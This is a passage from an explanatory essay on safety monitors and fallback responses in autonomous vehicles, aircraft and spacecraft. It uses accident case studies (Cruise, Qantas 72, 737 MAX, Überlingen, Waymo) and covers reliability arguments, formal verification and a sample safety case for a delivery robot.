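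| Fault that threatens the car's ability to drive | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| Complete loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The cars with the most serious faults therefore stop in the most dangerous places. The delivery robot that broke down on a railway crossing in Miami had the same problem.

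Suppose a damaged car can either wait 20 minutes in a live lane for a recovery truck or drive to a lay-by in one minute. Waiting in the lane is safer only if a minute of driving with the fault is more than 20 times as risky as a minute of standing there. To choose well, the car has to estimate how severe its fault is, and an underestimate could lead it to drive on with failing brakes.

### Why Cassini's safe mode had an exception

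A spacecraft can't stop either, but it can usually switch to *safe mode*, a predictable, low-power state in which it waits for engineers on Earth to find the problem. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from the NASA laboratory that ran many planetary missions, automatic fault protection should normally put the spacecraft in "a safe, commandable state". The state has to be commandable because engineers can't repair a spacecraft that no longer receives their instructions.

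Waiting often does little harm. Cassini, which orbited Saturn, entered safe mode on 2 November 2010 and stopped sending science data. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reported that the spacecraft would probably not resume full operations before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan nine days later. But Cassini had 53 more Titan flybys planned, so the mission could tolerate losing the data from one.

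The guide makes an exception for "critical event periods", and Cassini's arrival at Saturn in 2004 was one of these. To enter orbit, the spacecraft had to fire its engine for 96.4 minutes, Spaceflight Now reported before the event. If it had stopped braking and waited for help, it could have flown past the planet. Radio signals took about 84 minutes each way between Saturn and Earth, so no instruction could have arrived in time. Engineers therefore loaded the whole sequence in advance and programmed the computer to switch to a spare engine if the first one shut down early.

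Weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from faults supports this exception. If safe mode during the burn would lose the mission, it would do as much harm as the worst result of the fault. Even a fault known to be real would not justify safe mode, unless the spacecraft could still do something useful after missing Saturn.

Cassini also shows that a response may need to change after launch. A pressure regulator in the spacecraft's propulsion system malfunctioned in flight. Engineers had considered this failure too unlikely to protect against, so they had to write new responses to high and low pressure while the spacecraft was on its way.

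### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

A driverless Cruise car seriously worsened a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 by trying to reach a safe state. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward with her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Philip Koopman is a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless vehicles. The main events were:

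| Seconds from the driverless car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the driverless car's lane, at the last moment when braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The driverless car sends commands to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
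| 5.8 | A fault monitor triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car detected the collision, but its software wrongly classified it as a side impact. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate collisions could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the position, so the car moved forward.

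Cruise had programmed the collision response to treat every object except a vehicle as a possible person, so the software's failure to identify her as a pedestrian did not cause the pullover. The precaution was sensible, but the response also depended on where the person was, and the software had no equally cautious rule for an uncertain position.

A fault monitor then ended the pullover early. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the monitor treated this as a fault in the car. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor did not detect a person under the car, but stopping was the right response.

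The car was allowed to move without human approval. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the pullover was already under way. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote help is justified even if the car blocks traffic. He also suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly, though he has no direct evidence of this.

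Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That makes the details of the pullover fairly convincing, because they are damaging to the company. The commissioned investigators also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports in its investigation summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), that Cruise said a car with the update would have remained stationary in this collision. Cruise has since closed, so there will be no long operating record to show how well the new response works.

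### A false stall at 37,000 feet

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to bad data from one of three units that measured the aircraft's motion and the air around it.

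The bad data included brief, very high values for the angle of attack. If the true angle is too high, the wing stalls, so the flight computers were designed to lower the nose. They also had a procedure for rejecting bad readings:

1. In normal operation, the computers used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2, and checked all three units for consistency.
2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
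3. After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 as valid.

This procedure could handle a single false spike. On Flight 72, a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Unit 1 gave an angle of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used their average, about 26 degrees. Taking the middle of the three readings would have given the correct value of about 2.3. Airbus used the middle value for most other measurements, but the positions of the three angle-of-attack sensors made that method less suitable for angle of attack.

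Two protective functions responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the protections overrode his command for almost two seconds. The aircraft pitched down so sharply that unbelted people hit the ceiling. At the peak acceleration, someone without a seat belt would rise a metre relative to the cabin in about half a second. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

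Switching off the faulty unit's air data would have prevented both dives, but the pilots received no message instructing them to do this. They did receive many other warnings, including false alarms that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. The ATSB concluded that most crews would not have found the right switch in the two minutes between the first bad data and the first dive.

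Limits on the protections kept the accident from being worse. The protections could move the elevators only by a limited amount, and one of them would act near the ground only after two seconds of high readings. After the second dive, the computers' fault checks also switched the aircraft to a mode with fewer protections. The investigators thought it very unlikely that the same design flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

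Airbus first told pilots to switch off a unit that failed in this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure in December 2008, its crew switched off the unit within 28 seconds and avoided a dive. Airbus then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second rule and to reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings kept fluctuating.

This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flying hours, a rate that met the certification target for a failure of this severity. The protection may well have been worth having, since a real stall can kill everyone on board. But the flaw was avoidable. Airbus introduced it while fixing an earlier problem with the same software, and its safety analysis did not consider repeated spikes in the data.

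### The 737 MAX and repeated commands

False angle-of-attack readings had far worse results on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS function moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. MCAS could act against the pilots' commands based on a sensor reading, so it raised the same problem as a conventional safety monitor, although it wasn't one.

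On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigation's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), MCAS relied on this sensor alone, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. MCAS responded to the false reading as it would to a real danger, by pushing the nose down. The pilots pulled it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

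The pilots could take back control using two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. But the accident crew first had to work out what was wrong, while the same sensor was also causing other false warnings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, though the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations.

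Design was only part of the cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. The aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. If maintenance staff had replaced the sensor, this aircraft would probably have landed safely, but the weakness in MCAS would have remained. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that a similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia five months later, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded the model.

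Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and not act if they disagree. It also acts only once in response to each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome its command by pulling back. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which reading is wrong, but that matters less here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

On Flight 72, the computers had three sources of data and still acted on a false value, so adding a second sensor to MCAS, though an obvious improvement, was not a complete solution. The limits on how often and how strongly MCAS can act also protect the aircraft if both sensors fail in the same way.

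### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which gave correct instructions, but one crew followed a person instead. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' final report.

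TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. Within seconds of the TCAS command, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. The controller repeated the instruction 14 seconds later and the crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The aircraft collided about half a minute after that, at 35,400 feet.

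Either plan could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it:

| 757 | Tupolev | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, following TCAS | Climbs, following TCAS | They separate |
| Stays level, as the controller expected | Descends, following the controller | They separate, if the descent starts early enough |
| Descends, following TCAS | Descends, following the controller | They collide |

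The TCAS units on the two aircraft had exchanged data to choose opposite directions. The controller was not part of this exchange and did not know what the units had commanded. His instruction would have made sense if the 757 had stayed level.

The rules did not make clear whether instructions from TCAS or the controller took priority. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that a guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. It also quotes the BFU's conclusion that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also criticised controller training and safety management at the Swiss company Skyguide, so the unclear rules were only part of the cause.

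In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS command takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, reasoned that crews have only one procedure once TCAS gives a command, which is to follow it. If crews choose when to comply, neither crew can rely on the other aircraft to move in the expected direction.

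### When a whole fleet waits for help

Waymo's driverless taxis had a different coordination problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of some of the cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

When traffic lights lost power, the cars were designed to treat the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was young. The requests had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent them at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the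 congestion.

This can happen quickly. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. The backlog stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests.

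Waiting for confirmation may have been the safest choice for each car alone, since one stationary taxi only briefly blocks one lane, but hundreds of them can block a city's main roads. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, report that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed during the power cut, although Waymo blames the backlog in its own account and does not mention a loss of connection.

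Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began updating the fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. The company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. This shows that the basic procedure often worked, but a failure rate can't be calculated because the company did not report how many cars got stuck.

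### Where the lessons conflict

The Überlingen and 737 MAX accidents seem to support opposite rules about whether people or machines should have the final say. People would have lived at Überlingen if the crew had obeyed their automatic system, and on the 737 MAX if the pilots had been able to overrule theirs easily. A general rule of always favouring people or always favouring machines would therefore have made one of these accidents more likely.

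The two cases differ in which side had better information. The TCAS units had current data from both aircraft and had coordinated the directions of their commands, but the controller did not know about those commands. MCAS was relying on one faulty sensor, while the pilots had other instruments that disagreed with it. Designers should give authority to whichever side will usually have better information, and they have to decide this in advance because a crew may have only seconds. Under the TCAS rule, pilots will also follow a wrong command, but the rule is still a good one if wrong commands are rarer than the mistakes that crews and controllers would make without it.

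The 737 MAX case is also a reason to limit how often a protective function can act, but such a limit would have been wrong for Cassini. Its computer had to restart the braking burn if the engine stopped, because a partial burn might have lost the mission. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system likewise has to keep pulling up until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A strict limit suits functions like MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without them.

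Some safety responses leave more time to check the data than others. The Cruise car could not have waited for a remote operator before braking, but it had no urgent reason to move again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A machine that has stopped can often check the data more carefully before it moves again. Designers could therefore split a response into an immediate step that needs little evidence and a later step that needs much more.

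Waymo's experience complicates this advice, because asking for help works only if enough people are available to answer. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and usually unrelated to one another, so a company can probably employ enough people to handle the resulting requests. A power cut affects many cars at once, so the cars need a response to it that they can carry out alone.

After an earthquake, some cars might have hit people or debris and need a careful check before moving, while others would need to clear the road for ambulances. Remote staff might be unable to reach any of them. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman told Reuters that regulators should require proof that driverless taxis would handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, 2025).

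## How can a monitor be shown to be dependable?

A good safety monitor should fail so rarely that its makers cannot wait and count the failures, so they need an argument that it will work. A situation that defeats either the monitor or the task controller is likely to defeat the other, so the most tempting argument, which multiplies their failure rates, is normally wrong.

### Why failure rates do not multiply

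Suppose 1% of the situations a robot meets are hard, such as a child running out from behind a van into low sunlight. The task controller and the monitor each fail in 10% of hard situations and never fail in the others. Each therefore fails in one situation in 1,000 overall. But they fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

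The general formula adds a correction to the product:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance measures how much $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.000099, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

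Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point to careful experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. A second program can still reduce failures greatly, by a factor of ten in the example. But engineers rarely know the covariance for a particular system, so they cannot say how much a second program helps.

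### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this problem for systems in which one part is much simpler than the other. One of them had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system was allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands. That system had about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

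They call such a part "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs, though it may have harmless defects. Let $p_B$ now be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, instead of the rate at which it fails. Multiplication then becomes valid:

1. The system fails only if the task controller fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so this can happen only if the monitor is imperfect.
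3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the monitor. A hard situation can make an imperfect monitor more likely to fail, but it cannot make the monitor more likely to be imperfect.
4. The probability that the task controller fails and the monitor is imperfect is therefore $p_A \times p_B$. The system cannot fail more often than this, even if an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

For a machine that runs continuously, the result becomes a rate:

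$$\text{undetected failures per hour} \le M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1}.$$

$F_A$ is the rate of dangerous failures in the task controller, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them. $M_1$ is the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the task controller fails dangerously 0.0001 times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 0.001. The product is 0.0000001, or one undetected failure in 10 million hours. But if they share a sensor that fails dangerously 0.000001 times an hour, the sensor dominates the total:

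| Design | Undetected failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.000101 |
| Monitor with shared sensor | 0.0000011 |
| Monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect, with shared sensor | 0.00000101 |
| Original monitor with nothing shared | 0.0000001 |

Years of extra work on the monitor's software would reduce the total by about 8%. A separate sensor would reduce it by 91%, provided the two parts shared nothing else that could fail.

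### Where the numbers come from

The probability that a monitor is imperfect expresses how strongly its assessors believe that it has a critical fault. Nobody can measure this probability by counting, because there is only one monitor and it either has such a fault or does not. The assessors' evidence can include a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it and a long series of tests without failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible. A single failure during this assessment invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the monitor.

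Random tests can estimate the task controller's failure rate, as long as the tests resemble real operation. They can support claims of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000 demands.

Assessors' doubts about the two parts may also be connected. Someone who sees the task controller fail may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for shared causes. For a shutdown system, they suggest a failure probability of 0.001 for the main system, a 0.01 probability that the backup is imperfect, and an allowance of 0.00001. Multiplying the first two and adding the allowance gives 0.00002 per demand, half of it from the allowance. Guidance for civil nuclear power in the UK recommends claiming no less than 0.00001 for common-cause faults, so improving either part cannot bring the claimed total below that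 figure.

Tests are also poor evidence of perfection. A monitor with no faults and one that fails once in a billion demands will both pass every test that anyone can afford. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, report that, in the worst case, even an endless run of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore ask only for "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny value $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is the probability that the backup falls short of this, the bound becomes

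$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

Their example is a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.0001. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and $p_B$ is 0.01, the bound for the whole system is about 0.00011. This is about a ninth of the main system's failure probability, but eleven times the bound for a possibly perfect backup. A backup that will probably never fail in its lifetime may therefore be too unreliable to support a very low failure probability for the whole system.

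Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that the cautious assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does can lead to absurdly optimistic conclusions. If the main system fails once in a test and the backup works, assessors who hold this assumption must conclude that the backup is perfect. Popov shows that the assumption stays cautious if neither part fails during testing, but not if the main system does. It is useful for calculating an upper limit from fixed numbers, but assessors should not use it to learn from tests.

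### Adding false alarms to the calculation

A monitor adds a risk of its own, because it can interrupt a machine that is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby combine both kinds of error in one formula:

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1\left(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}\right) + c_2\left(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2}\right).$$

The cost of an undetected failure is $c_1$, and the cost of a false alarm is $c_2$. $M_2$ is the rate of false alarms from shared parts. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, and $F_{B2}$ is how often a monitor with such a fault would give them.

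Suppose the sensor shared by the monitor in the table causes 0.0001 false alarms an hour, and there is a 5% chance that the monitor has a fault that would cause another 0.01 an hour. The expected total is 0.0006 false alarms an hour, or one in about 1,700 hours. If an undetected failure is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk is equivalent to 0.0011 + 0.0006 = 0.0017 false alarms an hour. Without the monitor it would be 0.101, so the monitor reduces the risk about sixtyfold.

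A false alarm might be as bad as an undetected failure if the response shut down an aircraft's controls. The risk would then be 0.601 with the monitor and still 0.101 without it, so the same monitor would make the aircraft about six times as dangerous. Designers can make false alarms rarer, but choosing a milder response, such as warning the pilots, is often easier.

### A correct monitor can check the wrong property

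These formulas cover faults in the monitor, but a monitor without faults can still check something only loosely related to the danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents on Airbus aircraft.

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty, and those feeding the other two engines were very low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in use could not send data, so the correct commands it calculated never reached the pumps.

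A separate device checked the fuel levels and could warn when they were low. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The mistake about what counted as a healthy computer therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning. This was a common-cause failure in the design requirements, and separate hardware could not have prevented it.

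They argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms, so the designers would have had no reason to suppress the warning. They recommend taking such properties from the safety case. A monitor that checks critical software against its detailed requirements will find little, because the software usually meets them. The mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

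The second incident happened on 12 May 1997, when American Airlines Flight 903, an A300, stalled several times in succession. A monitor checked whether data from the aircraft's internal network was physically plausible. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a network fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

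This monitor worked as its designers had specified, and a proof of its software would have succeeded. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably the wrong design, because it could not distinguish a network fault from a violent manoeuvre. They suggest alternatives such as checksums, which are extra numbers sent with the data to show whether it has changed on the way, and which would have matched however fast the aircraft rolled.

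The property a monitor checks may match the danger well in some situations and badly in others, so the monitor has a failure rate even if its software is perfect. Suppose it misses 2% of the task controller's dangerous failures for this reason. At the earlier figure of 0.0001 failures an hour, this adds 0.000002 undetected failures an hour, almost twice the total for the monitor with the shared sensor.

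### What researchers have proved about collision avoidance

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a model of a system always has a stated property. Unlike a test, it covers every case in the model, so it is the strongest evidence that a monitor is perfect, although it does not cover anything outside the model.

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners that looks up its advice in a table, is among the best-studied examples. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) explains that a direct proof is impractical because the table has more than 29 million regions, which would create at least half a trillion cases.

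Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead defined a safe region for each piece of advice, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They then compared these regions with the table and found that parts of it passed, but that its advice was unsafe in some situations.

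*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents the theorem that the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe region and certain other conditions hold. Researchers have defined this region in two ways. One definition requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment, which is easy to understand but slow to check. The other divides the region into cases that a computer can check quickly in flight. The guarantee extends to the quick version only if the two definitions agree.

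The other conditions include how the pilot responds. For a first instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the model assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude, the pilot then needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, including the reaction time. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, gaining 100 feet takes about 15.6 seconds, and an instruction that was safe in the proof may come too late.

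The early proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. If it starts to climb at the same rate, the gap stops growing. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, from certain starting conditions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other does. They had to assume a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can accelerate, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. The proof shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to fly it.

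### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace such tables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each from ACAS Xu, a related system that tells aircraft which way to turn. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original verification took from seconds to days, and it never finished on some problems. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each.

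These checks cover what a network advises in a given situation. They do not prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the situation the network must respond to next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) included this feedback and found the compressed prototype unsafe.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) combines the two approaches. It uses the proved safe regions as a specification and checks whether a network ever gives advice that the proof does not allow. If the network never does, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay in the safe region for any length of time.

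One study tested networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. It covered eight cases, which differed in the network's previous advice, and the other aircraft always flew level. The networks were safe in two cases, after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and unsafe in the other six. In one unsafe example, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend. The two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

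Even the two successful proofs hold only for level flight. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found unsafe advice in both cases. They also left out the network's "clear of conflict" message. For one unsafe case, they mapped 49,428 regions where the network gives bad advice. That number doesn't measure how often an aircraft would enter one, but engineers could use the map to retrain the network or decide when a backup should take over.

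The same method exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed. The researchers trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind, and it performed very well on average. Verification showed that it was unsafe across large parts of its range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

### Proving the switch instead of the controller

If the task controller is too complex to verify, engineers can prove that the switch to the backup works whatever the controller does. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did this at NASA with a computer-checked proof. To use it, a designer has to show three things:

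1. The machine starts in a safe state.
2. While the task controller is in charge, the machine stays safe between checks and reaches any handover in a state that the backup can deal with.
3. From every such state, the backup keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

They applied this to a drone that must stay inside a circular area. An unverified controller flies it in the inner part. When the drone enters a warning zone around the edge, a backup turns it towards the centre. The monitor checks the drone's position at intervals, so the drone may already be some way into the zone when the backup takes over. The zone is wide enough if its width equals the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its turning radius.

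For example, a drone that flies at up to 25 metres per second and turns at 0.5 radians per second has a turning radius of 50 metres. If the monitor checks five times a second, the zone must be 105 metres wide. If it checks only once a second, the width rises to 125 metres. The proof therefore gives engineers a timing requirement they can test.

The proof holds even if the task controller is a neural network that nobody understands, but it assumes that the drone stays within a speed limit and turns as the model predicts. It also leaves out altitude. If a strong wind carries the drone faster than the limit, the proof no longer applies.

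### NASA's preliminary recommendations

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out NASA's preliminary recommendations for aircraft that rely on such monitors and backups. They want the safety functions to be simpler than the system they watch, possible to verify and harmless when nothing is wrong. Several recommendations would address the failures described above:

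- Developers should derive what the monitor checks from system-level requirements and a safety analysis, and have experts in the field validate the requirements.
- The monitor should confirm that its inputs are valid, and should be as independent as possible of the system it watches.
- A condition that disables the main system must not also disable the monitor or the backup.
- Developers should verify that the backup is safe from every state in which it might take over.
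- The monitor must act early enough for the backup to work, and switching between controllers must not make the aircraft unstable.
- The safety analysis should include hazards that the monitor itself creates.

On Flight 903, the monitor rejected valid data that looked impossible, which shows that checking inputs can be dangerous. Brat and Pai would allow more false alarms from a monitor for a more serious danger. That is reasonable only if the response to a false alarm does little harm.

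NASA's most debatable recommendation is that developers should still assure the task controller when they use a monitor. An ASTM industry standard is more permissive and supports using monitors with functions that have not gone through the traditional process, though it warns against using monitors to make up for poor design. Much of the appeal of runtime assurance is that it allows the use of software that nobody can fully verify, so NASA's position could make it less useful.

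The two-channel formula supports NASA's position, because its limit on the rate of undetected failures is proportional to the task controller's failure rate. If a monitor has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect and the task controller fails once in 10,000 hours, the limit is one undetected failure in 10 million hours. If the controller fails once an hour, the limit is one in 1,000 hours. Developers therefore need good evidence that a monitored controller rarely fails, though they don't need to prove it correct.

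### A safety case for one priority rule

To see how this evidence fits together, suppose a company wants to justify one rule for its delivery robot. If the safety monitor predicts that the robot will hit someone, its command to stop overrides the task controller. The robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second on the pavements of one town. The safety case has to support at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
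|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor detects anyone within 2.5 metres in the robot's path | A calculation of the smallest object its laser scanner can detect at that distance, and tests with children, wheelchairs and dark clothing | Heavy rain or a dirty scanner |
| Timing: the brakes act within 0.2 seconds | A proved limit on computing time, and measurements with the processor fully loaded | A rare delay that the model leaves out |
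| Authority: the stop command always reaches the brakes | A proof of the switching logic, and tests in which the task controller keeps demanding full speed | A maintenance mode that bypasses the monitor |
| Response: the robot slows at 2 metres per second squared and can stand safely where it stops | Braking tests on slopes and wet leaves, and a route that avoids railway crossings | Worn brakes or a blocked route |
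| Independence: no single fault disables both the task controller and the monitor | An analysis of shared sensors, power and software, and tests that disable each in turn | A mistake in requirements that both follow |

The claims depend on one another. The robot needs 0.86 metres to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.52 metres while it stops. These distances add up to 2.38 metres, which leaves a margin of 12 centimetres. If the brakes act 0.04 seconds late, the margin is gone. If worn brakes slow the robot only half as quickly, the monitor has to detect the person more than four metres away. The company also needs a test that finds worn brakes before they become that worn.

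Doubts about the claims also add up. If the company is 98% confident in each of the five, its confidence that all of them are true could be as low as 90%. Another careful proof of the switching logic would barely change this if most of the doubt is about detection in the rain.

A reviewer should also ask whether the rule covers the harm that matters. In Tallinn, passengers were hurt when their bus braked for a delivery robot that never touched them. A robot could satisfy all five claims and still cause that accident, because the monitor checks only whether the robot will hit someone. Preventing it would take another rule about entering roads, supported by its own evidence.

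The case also has to include the conditions under which it stops applying. If the company sends the robot to a hillier town or loads it with heavier parcels, the robot's stopping distance may change even though the software has not. The company then has to repeat the braking tests before relying on the 2.5-metre figure again.

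## What do tests and operating records show?

Once the delivery company has written its safety case, it can run the robot and count collisions. A long period without a collision is encouraging, but a robot with a serious flaw might also complete thousands of trips without hitting anyone.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the robot has on average λ collisions per trip, and the trips are independent of each other. The probability of completing *n* trips without a collision is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest collision rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

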